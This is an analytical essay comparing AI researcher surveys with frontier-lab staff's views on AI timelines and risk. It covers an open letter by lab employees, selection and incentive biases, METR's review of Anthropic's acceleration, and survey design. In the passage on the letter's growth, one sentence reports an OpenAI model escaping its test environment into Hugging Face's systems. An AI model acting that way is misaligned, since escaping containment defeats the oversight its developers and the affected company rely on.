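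These comparisons set the surveys against one company leader, who chose to publish his forecast. Colleagues who expect slower progress have less reason to publish theirs. It would be fairer to ask a broad sample of lab staff a question that ESPAI already uses, ideally the one about when machines could do an AI researcher's job, because that is much closer than HLMI to what Clark and OpenAI are predicting.

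## How do lab staff's stated views on risk compare with the surveys?

Lab staff are probably about as worried about an AI catastrophe as published authors are, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a large difference in either direction. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at AI companies signed a letter warning that AI could soon advance too fast for anyone to control. That is far more lab staff than any interview study or staff poll has reached. But the signers didn't have to give a probability, and most of their colleagues didn't sign.

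### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In the letter, published on July 28, 2026, the signatories write that the leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI capabilities would then advance faster than people can understand or control. They argue that society may need to buy time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

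The OpenAI and Anthropic staff who signed the letter want governments to have a way to slow AI development later, and want other countries to be able to verify its use, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. They aren't asking anyone to slow down now. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized the letter.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 two days later, and the programmer Simon Willison gives a total of 1,324 from early August. Most of the names were there at the start, so the organizers had probably collected them privately, and employees outside their circles may not have heard about the letter until it came out.

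The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) preserved a copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134 people who signed, 533 work at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 work elsewhere, mostly at smaller AI companies such as Thinking Machines. In total, 267 people signed anonymously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that xAI is conspicuously missing.

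The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They also include many people whom a list of conference authors could easily miss, such as engineers who work on training infrastructure and chips. Concern about losing control therefore extends beyond safety teams. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the Anthropic team that trains Claude's base models, wrote that AI does more of the team's work every month and that rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society".

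OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies after it appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### The share of staff who signed

Mowshowitz reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's number of signatures as of the evening of July 28 by its headcount on LinkedIn. The last column of the table adds a rough adjustment, which assumes that all the signatories work in research or engineering and that half to four-fifths of the staff do, as in the earlier estimate of how many lab staff appear on author lists.

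| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of all staff | Highest plausible share of research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 12% to 20% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4% to 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 2% to 4% |
| Together | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 5% to 8% |

The adjusted shares are too high, because the signatories also include recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer. The Google figures are also mismatched, because the 199 signatories come from all over Google, including its cloud business, but the headcount is for Google DeepMind alone. LinkedIn also lists far more DeepMind employees than Wikipedia's figure of about 6,000 for 2025, and using the smaller figure would make the share larger.

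These shares would not be survey results even if the headcount were exact. Surveyors ask a defined group of people a question and record who says no. The letter shows only who signed, so an employee who read it and disagreed looks the same as one who never saw it.

The letter can't show whether Anthropic's staff are more or less worried than the authors surveyed in ESPAI. In 2023, 47% of the authors who got the general question gave extinction or similar disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. If every signatory at Anthropic would do the same and nobody else there would, the share at Anthropic would be 9.8%, or at most about 20% of its research and engineering staff, well below 47%. If everyone who didn't sign would also answer 10% or more, the share would be 100%, and the letter is compatible with both results.

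### What signing says about probability

The lower of those two extremes assumes that everyone who signed sees at least a 10% risk, which is doubtful. The signatories are asking for precautions, which people can support whether they put the risk at 1% or 20%. ESPAI's results show that people with modest risk estimates often support precautions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, although the median risk estimate was only 5% to 10%.

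Seventy signatories left public comments, and their views range widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race" and says survival depends on slowing it down together. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, calls building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". But Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, doesn't think progress is dangerously fast yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are most likely but considers the risk of catastrophe high enough to take seriously.

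Mowshowitz reads the letter as proof that many lab employees expect AI research to accelerate soon and "are terrified of what might happen next". The first claim is reasonable. The second fits the comments from Gao and Edwards-Appell but not those from Hadfield or Kratzer, and most signatories left no comment.

Few of these statements give a figure for the risk. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, writes that most industry leaders see an "uncomfortably high" chance of things going terribly wrong, but he doesn't say how high. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction, says experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilization is 2% to 20% or over 90%. ESPAI's latest median of 10% and mean of 18% are both within the lower range. But Soares is an outsider giving his impression of expert opinion, and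 he was using it to argue that the letter was too mild.

Some very worried employees may have refused to sign for the same reason, and others because they distrust the proposed remedy. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls his endorsement conflicted, because he is wary of what governments might do with such powerful technology. A colleague with the same fears about AI could easily have declined to sign.

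### Earlier statements, and the employer's influence

Two earlier statements help show how much the number of signatures depends on who asks and for what. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

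Pollsters later put the same sentence to other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Hardly any of those voters would have signed an open letter about AI. People are far more likely to agree with a statement when a pollster asks than to sign one on their own initiative, and the same is probably true of lab staff.

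The second statement, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was a letter by current and former employees of frontier AI companies. It listed a loss of control that could end in human extinction among the risks, but its main demands were about speech. The signers wanted companies to stop using agreements that prevent employees from criticizing them over risks. Only 13 people signed, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill.

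The increase from 13 signatures to more than 1,100 in two years may partly reflect greater concern. AI systems had become much more capable, and earlier in July 2026 an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the 2024 signatories were publicly criticizing their employers, while those at Anthropic in 2026 were signing the same letter as their chief executive. The share of anonymous signatures also fell from nearly half to about a quarter, which suggests that signing felt safer.

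The employer's position could also partly explain why Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, since the company has always presented itself as focused on safety. They may also have found it easier to sign, or harder to refuse, once Amodei and several other founders had signed.

### A survey in which 3% named existential risk

A much larger survey seems to show that hardly any AI researchers are worried about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers share work before or instead of publishing it formally. The papers were from January 2020 to February 2024 and covered AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The team invited 99,516 of these people,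 chosen at random, and analyzed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024.

This list is broader than ESPAI's because it covers four years instead of one and includes papers that never appeared at a conference, so it should include more lab staff. It still leaves out anyone who hasn't written a paper. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organizations, and the team didn't report separate results for frontier labs.

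AI Impacts gives the response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey as 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey, ESPAI. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 4% counts only the responses that O'Donovan's team analyzed, while the 15% counts everyone who answered anything. O'Donovan and colleagues, who offered no payment, report a rate of 7.6% based on everyone who started their survey, which is still only about half of ESPAI's rate.

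One of their questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" 3,718 respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk, which the team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, accounted for 3.4%.

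That figure depends on how broadly existential risk is defined. Another 4.0% of the answers were about keeping AI aligned or under control, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% about unspecified dangers and 1.0% about people losing their agency or sense of meaning. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, though the true share is lower if some answers were counted in more than one category.

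Karanam, who sorted most of the responses, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers in industry and academia named existential risk about equally often. But company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and they named hype as their main worry more often (7% against 4%). These differences suggest that researchers at companies are slightly less alarmed, though this may not be true at frontier labs.

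### How 3% and 5% can both be true

ESPAI's 5% is the median probability that respondents gave for extinction, while the other survey's 3% is the share of people who named extinction. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may also be almost certain that AI will spread misinformation, and may well name misinformation as the greater worry. If every researcher felt that way, ESPAI's median would still be 5%, but nobody in the other survey would name extinction.

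Question format also matters. ESPAI asks every respondent to put a number on the risk of extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues let people answer in their own words. AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, says that, based on informal impressions, researchers seem to worry more about other issues than about extinction.

The high estimates in ESPAI are harder to reconcile with the 3%. In its 2024 wave, 26% of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 25% or more. In the other survey, at most 12% named anything close to that as their main worry. If the two groups of respondents are comparable, more than half of the people who gave those high estimates must be more worried about something else. Some might be, if they expect the catastrophe to be centuries away. But many of the high estimates may instead be quick guesses that people don't take very seriously, or worried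 researchers may be more likely to answer ESPAI.

### Do worried researchers answer ESPAI more often?

Several researchers have accused ESPAI of exaggerating alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster, and that some require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions didn't explain how AI would cause extinction.

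Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected to the list of venues, which leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that senior people with full inboxes ignore survey invitations, as she did. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from backers of effective altruism.

Grace replied that the public needs to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that she has also written about the arguments against it. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, she says that changing the logos and affiliations in the 2022 invitations made no consistent difference to the response rate, although she doesn't regard this as a careful experiment. About 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and extinction first comes up on the third page.

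Dietterich is a clear example of someone whose opinions kept him out of the results. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined its survey explain why. Only 12 did, and two said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. Grace thinks people like this could make up something like 10% of nonrespondents, though she considers even that unlikely. Ten percent of nonrespondents would be 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023. If all of them would have put the risk of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share who put it at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%.

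The opposite problem, extra enthusiasm among worried researchers, could matter more. In an online discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if they were three times as likely to answer as everyone else. The correction is

true odds = observed odds / k

where k is how many times as likely they are to answer. If 40% of respondents see at least a 10% risk, the observed odds are 40 to 60. With k = 3, the true share would be about 18%. Christiano finds a factor that large implausible, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. With k = 1.5, which is closer to the largest differences that the survey found between demographic groups, the true share would be 31%.

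By the same formula, the median for an extremely bad outcome would drop below 5% if people who gave at least 5% were more than about 1.4 times as likely to answer as those who gave less, which isn't a large difference. But the median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, so greater interest in the subject among respondents probably doesn't explain the 5% figure. That interest could still inflate the share of respondents with very high estimates.

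It is also somewhat unclear what people mean by "5%". In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, respondents who first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than other respondents did. Grace answers that people thinking of a tiny number would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers have so far seen such a large effect only once.

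### More worried than authors, or less?

People who worry about AI may be slightly more likely to answer ESPAI, but they are far more likely to sign a public letter about the danger. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of what the typical lab employee thinks than a survey would be, despite its prominent signatories. The two surveys that compare industry with academia found almost no difference in concern about extinction, but neither can separate frontier labs from other companies.

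One reason to expect somewhat more concern at the labs is that their staff may know more about AI safety than the average author. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. But, as with the similar pattern in ESPAI, some people may have learned about AI safety because they were already worried.

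The dates also make the comparison harder. The lab staff signed in July 2026, soon after a serious incident, while ESPAI's latest respondents answered in December 2024. The respondents' median on the general question had doubled between the previous two waves, and it may have risen again since. Some of the lab staff's apparent alarm could be due to when they signed, and ESPAI's respondents might share it if asked now.

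A median of 3% among lab staff would fit this evidence, as would 20%. The evidence that staff are more concerned than survey respondents is strongest at Anthropic, where about one employee in ten signed, but even there the views of the rest are unknown.

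## Are lab staff better informed, or selected and paid to believe?

Lab staff are probably both better informed than other researchers and more inclined to believe in rapid progress. Their forecasts deserve extra weight on what AI software will do in the next year or two, because they see results months before anyone else. Their forecasts deserve much less extra weight on HLMI, and hardly any on extinction.

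The case for trusting lab staff more depends on three claims: that they see unreleased models and internal results, that this information improves forecasts, and that they say what they think. The evidence for their access is good, but the other two claims are only partly true.

### What lab staff can see

By early November 2026 Anthropic had trained three models it hadn't released, including one finished in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Its employees were already using such models in their work. Some staff may also see internal tests of how well models do AI research and data on whether that research is speeding up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions both among the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's risk report.

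The extra information can change conclusions about the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue this.

Access varies within a company, though. An engineer who maintains the billing system may have used the newest model without seeing its training results.

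### How much is a head start worth?

If lab staff see a model six months before everyone else, they should be able to form the opinion now that other researchers will form in six months. The last two shifts in ESPAI's HLMI date were 13 and five years, and each took about 14 months. At those rates, a six-month lead would justify a date roughly two to six years earlier than other researchers give. Lab staff may expect HLMI as much as ten years sooner than others do, so seeing models early could explain a good part of the difference but probably not all of it.

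GPT-4 may be the best example of a valuable head start. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months testing it before its release in March 2023, so some employees had used it before ChatGPT came out. They could have made a large part of that 13-year revision to their forecasts before most authors on ESPAI's list had any reason to revise theirs.

Some inside information is worth more than early news because a whole forecast can depend on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters gave 8%, which rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI does month-long research projects better than people. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how good AI will get at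 research, which lab staff are best placed to foresee.

Inside knowledge could also make lab staff expect slower progress. Companies seldom publish their failures, so an employee who has watched a promising method fail three times knows something that outsiders don't.

### Believers take the job

People who expect rapid progress have more reason to join a company that is betting on it. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect HLMI within 20 years and are three times as likely as the other half to join a frontier lab. Three-quarters of lab staff will then expect HLMI within 20 years, even if they learn nothing from working there.

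Selection doesn't make lab staff wrong. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2019 because they expected larger language models to keep improving was right about that. But they held that opinion before they arrived, so it isn't evidence of what people learn inside the lab.

Colleagues also share assumptions, which reduces the value of asking many of them. If n people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is about as accurate as that of

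n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, 100 employees are worth about three independent forecasters. Asking 1,000 would hardly help. The formula applies equally to professors who go to the same conferences.

### Do staff say what they think?

Many lab employees own shares or options in their company. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic was preparing in early November 2026 to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever. Its staff stood to gain financially if other people believed AI was progressing rapidly.

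An engineer gains almost nothing by exaggerating in an anonymous questionnaire, since one answer won't move the share price. But people can talk themselves into believing something that makes their work seem important and their shares valuable, and anonymity doesn't prevent that. A chief executive who is raising money has a more direct reason to make bold claims, so salesmanship is a stronger reason to discount what leaders say than what staff say.

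Companies also have reasons to play progress down. Evidence that AI is speeding up research can bring extra obligations under a company's own safety policy and attract regulators. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its review of the February report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.

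A stock market listing can encourage candor too, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Anthropic's filing for its listing warns that the company may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Pistillo and colleagues report. (Lawyers tend to put every imaginable risk into these filings, so the warning is less striking than it would be elsewhere.)

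Lab staff can answer honestly and still give poor estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

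METR's own estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. The two numbers don't necessarily conflict. If AI makes a share p of the necessary work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If tasks that take up about 55% of the work time (p) become 12 times faster (s), overall speed doubles. Employees could be right about the speedup on their own tasks while the other 45% of the time, such as waiting for experiments to finish, limits the overall gain.

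Confidentiality also makes staff forecasts hard to evaluate. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a post reprinted by ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Similarly, an employee can say "2028" but can't explain why, so outsiders can't distinguish a forecast based on a secret result from one based on a casual conversation.

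### The pressure on academics

Academics have their own incentives, some of which favor doubt. Academics told Field and colleagues that academia rewards criticism and that people in it remember decades of broken promises about AI. A professor without access to huge amounts of computing power may also prefer to believe that progress depends on new ideas, because universities can still contribute those.

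Academics have incentives too, since excitement about AI brings universities grants, students and consulting work. It would be unfair to discount only lab staff's views because of their incentives, but it's hard to say how much to discount either group's.

### How to separate knowledge from selection

An ordinary survey reaches lab staff only after they have joined. A better test would ask the same people before and after they take the job, and ask similar people who stay at universities at the same times. The answers in this table are invented:

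| Median years until HLMI | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who join a lab | 20 | 12 |
| Similar researchers who stay at universities | 24 | 20 |

The people who joined the lab already expected HLMI four years sooner than the others did, which is a selection effect. Two years later the gap was eight years. Something that happened at the lab probably caused the additional four, unless the people who joined were already changing their minds faster.

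If working at a lab changes researchers' views, the cause could be what they learn there, but it could also be their shares or the influence of colleagues who hold those views. Surveying them again after they leave would help separate these causes, because they should retain what they learned for a while, whereas the wish to agree with an employer should fade. If their answers moved back toward those of university researchers within a few months, the lab's influence was probably social or financial. Leavers are not typical employees, though, since some quit because they have lost faith in the company's plans and others because those plans alarm them. Many also keep their shares, so they still have a financial interest in the company.

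The timing of forecast changes could also help distinguish between these explanations. If lab staff have useful private information, their forecasts should move before a major model release, and other researchers' forecasts should move in the same direction after it. Staff who merely believe in fast progress would not change their forecasts first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated surveys such as LEAP may help identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

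### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The closest thing to such a test is METR's visit to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its researchers examined internal benchmark scores, staff polls and data on training, and conducted about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

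METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's researchers hadn't chosen to work for Anthropic, and METR takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it access to their models. Neither selection nor owning shares can easily explain why the team raised its estimate.

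The information then changed forecasts elsewhere. The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes AI forecasts, had reported in August that its timelines were only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. Five days after METR published its findings, all the group's forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

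This is good evidence that inside information matters to forecasters. It is weaker evidence that it makes their forecasts more accurate, because 2027 isn't over. METR also measured progress with Anthropic's own index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR's researchers also spent weeks talking to Anthropic's, so they could have absorbed some of the same assumptions.

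Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed METR to tell them this. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said publicly that AI was speeding up their work, and about six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times. That estimate was closer to METR's result than Greenblatt's was. Even so, in *Quickly, There's No Time* Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

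### How the surveys' forecasts have turned out

ESPAI's 2023 respondents may have been far too cautious about mathematics. Grace and colleagues asked when a range of tasks would become feasible, and three of the latest dates were for intellectual work that AI companies now say they have done or nearly done:

| Task | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Evidence by November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
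| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (27 years) | OpenAI says its AI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem | A company's claim, with a machine-checked proof |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 (22 years) | The same result | Met, if the claim holds |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 (19 years) | In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment and a person set the direction | Undecided |

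Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The scale of the effort doesn't disqualify the result, because ESPAI counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it.

Pistillo and colleagues rely on OpenAI's account and didn't test the proof themselves. A machine check shows that each step follows from the one before, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in the computer's formal language matches the intended problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding its prize, so official recognition can't come before 2028.

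The machine learning paper is harder to judge. Anthropic's project came close to what the survey describes, but a person chose the subject, and the company is again describing its own work. One successful project also doesn't show that AI can produce high-quality papers whenever someone asks.

A 50% date of 2050 still leaves some chance of success by 2026. If respondents' forecasts had the same shape as the exponential curve for HLMI, they gave each of these tasks about a 7% to 10% chance of being achieved within three years, and events with those odds do happen. The three tasks are also closely related, so success at all of them would be more like one surprise than three.

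LEAP has also underestimated AI progress in at least one case. Its median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but AI systems have reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

These misses suggest that experts outside the labs underestimate how fast AI is improving at mathematics and programming. To know whether lab staff would have done better, we would need forecasts they made at the same time about the same tasks. The LEAP figure is a median for all its experts, and even a separate score for the leading companies would depend on about 20 people.

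### How insiders' forecasts have turned out

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't specify whose code, but his own company, Anthropic, is a favorable place to check. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at over 90% by November.

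On those figures, Anthropic probably passed 90% between May and November 2026, 8 to 14 months after Amodei's deadline. It also missed his deadline for "essentially all". But Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Someone who dismissed the forecast as absurd and expected 20% by now would have been much further off than Amodei about Anthropic, though perhaps not about an ordinary company.

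A large share of code also doesn't mean AI does most of the valuable work. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and an AI system adds 900 lines of routine tests. The AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineer writes as much as before.

Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to research. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. Claude didn't work fully autonomously on any part of the research that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the boundaries between levels of automation weren't obvious in advance.

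Anthropic also reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. This suggests that human attention still limits the work, and that more automation could speed it up considerably. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday, but this ratio doesn't measure what the effort produces, which can be a discovery or useless code.

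OpenAI met its best-known deadline, at least by its own assessment. In October 2025 it set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6 it announced that it had one. The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Whether a system that needs that much help qualifies as a research intern is partly a matter of judgment.

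The forecasts of Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, show how much a verdict can depend on its date. In April 2025 he and his coauthors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and AI research by 2027. They later moved fully autonomous programming to the early 2030s, and he wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. (He added that his group had expected it to take longer than 2027 even when the scenario came out.)

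AI then got better at programming faster than the group expected. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). After METR's visit, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario in *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. The scenario's deadline hasn't arrived, so it would be premature for a critic to have called it a miss at the start of 2026 or for a supporter to call it a success in November.

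Insiders haven't all erred in the same direction. Amodei expected AI to take over coding too soon, and Zuckerberg said that AI agents had disappointed him. Kokotajlo revised his dates in both directions, and METR's outsiders expected too little acceleration. A handful of famous predictions isn't enough to estimate how accurate lab staff are in general.

### Why good short-term forecasts aren't enough

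How well someone predicts benchmarks a year ahead is a weak guide to whether they are right about HLMI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of a contest to predict AI progress in 2025. The median forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on company revenue. The median participant expected HLMI, defined to include only cognitive tasks, by 2030. But participants who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later.

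The reason this matters is clear from the rule for updating on evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(result if HLMI is near) / P(result if HLMI is far off)

If both groups predict the same benchmark scores, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the scores barely change the odds. A lab employee could forecast next year's coding results perfectly, but if the other group made the same forecast, her accuracy would give us no reason to prefer her date for HLMI.

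Benchmarks also measure a narrow kind of ability. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models scored higher than people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. HLMI includes physical work too. ESPAI's 2023 respondents expected it to take 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home, and early access to a language model is little help in forecasting when that will happen.

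Respondents' dates for HLMI weren't closely tied to their dates for particular tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the forecast for HLMI moved earlier by 13. Either something besides expected progress on those tasks changed respondents' minds, or their answers about HLMI are very unstable. Respondents could therefore be right about the tasks and still be wrong about HLMI.

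The record is even less useful on extinction. Lab staff may know how often their models disobey instructions, but the outcome also depends on governments, competitors and safety methods that nobody has invented yet. Forecasters also can't build up a score, because extinction can happen only once. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the odds favoring the 10% estimate over the 1% estimate by only about 9%.

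## How could a survey reach the missing researchers?

The most practical approach is probably to build a second list of the people named in the labs' model reports and survey them alongside the usual conference authors. At least 100 lab staff, and preferably 200, would have to respond for their results to be useful on their own.

A better list would fix the undercoverage, but many lab staff would still ignore the email, and some would worry about what their employer might think. So the survey also has to make answering safe and worth their time.

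### Where the names could come from

Labs sometimes credit the people who worked on a model. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 names more than 200 people, as the reference list in Field and colleagues' interview study shows. A surveyor could gather the credits from every major model report of the past two years, remove duplicates, check where each person works now and look for an address. Anyone could check the resulting list against the reports, which is also the main advantage of an author list.

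The main drawback is the labor. If checking one person and finding an address takes ten minutes, 5,000 names would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work.

Contributor lists have gaps too. A lab decides whom to credit and can name nobody. The lists also go out of date. For example, the GPT-4 credits include Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since left OpenAI. People who spent the year on a model that the lab abandoned won't appear, although they may know best which methods don't work.

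Profiles on professional networking sites can fill some of these gaps. A search for people who list OpenAI as their employer and have "research" or "engineer" in their job title would find recent hires and people who aren't credited in any report. But profiles can be wrong or out of date, so a surveyor would have to check a sample by hand. Staff on the most secretive teams may not have a profile.

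The employer has the most complete list of its researchers and could send the invitation itself. Coverage would be excellent and the cost low, but many researchers might still not respond. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025) describes a survey of employees at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center. The team recruited participants through mailing lists and talks at the laboratory, and got 80 responses.

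Employees may also give safer answers when the invitation comes from management, and a company that expects embarrassing results can refuse to take part. It would help if an outside team wrote the questions and kept the answers on its own server, with the company supplying only the number of people it invited.

A recruited panel such as Murphy and colleagues' LEAP could also add a quota of, say, 40 people from each of five labs and keep recruiting until it had filled every place. This is expensive, because the organizers have to pay members and keep them interested for years, but it would let them follow researchers who change jobs. The group might still be unrepresentative, because if it takes 1,000 invitations to fill 40 places, those who accept may be the people who most enjoy forecasting.

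The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter would be a poor list to sample from. The list has more than 800 names and would be easy to use, but people signed the letter because of their opinions about AI.

### How to combine two lists

Some people will be on both the author list and the lab list, and a surveyor who simply added the results together would count them twice. Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, explains the usual solution, called dual-frame estimation, which the statistician H. O. Hartley set out in 1962. It sorts people into three groups. The figures here are invented, and the question is whether people expect some AI milestone by 2035:

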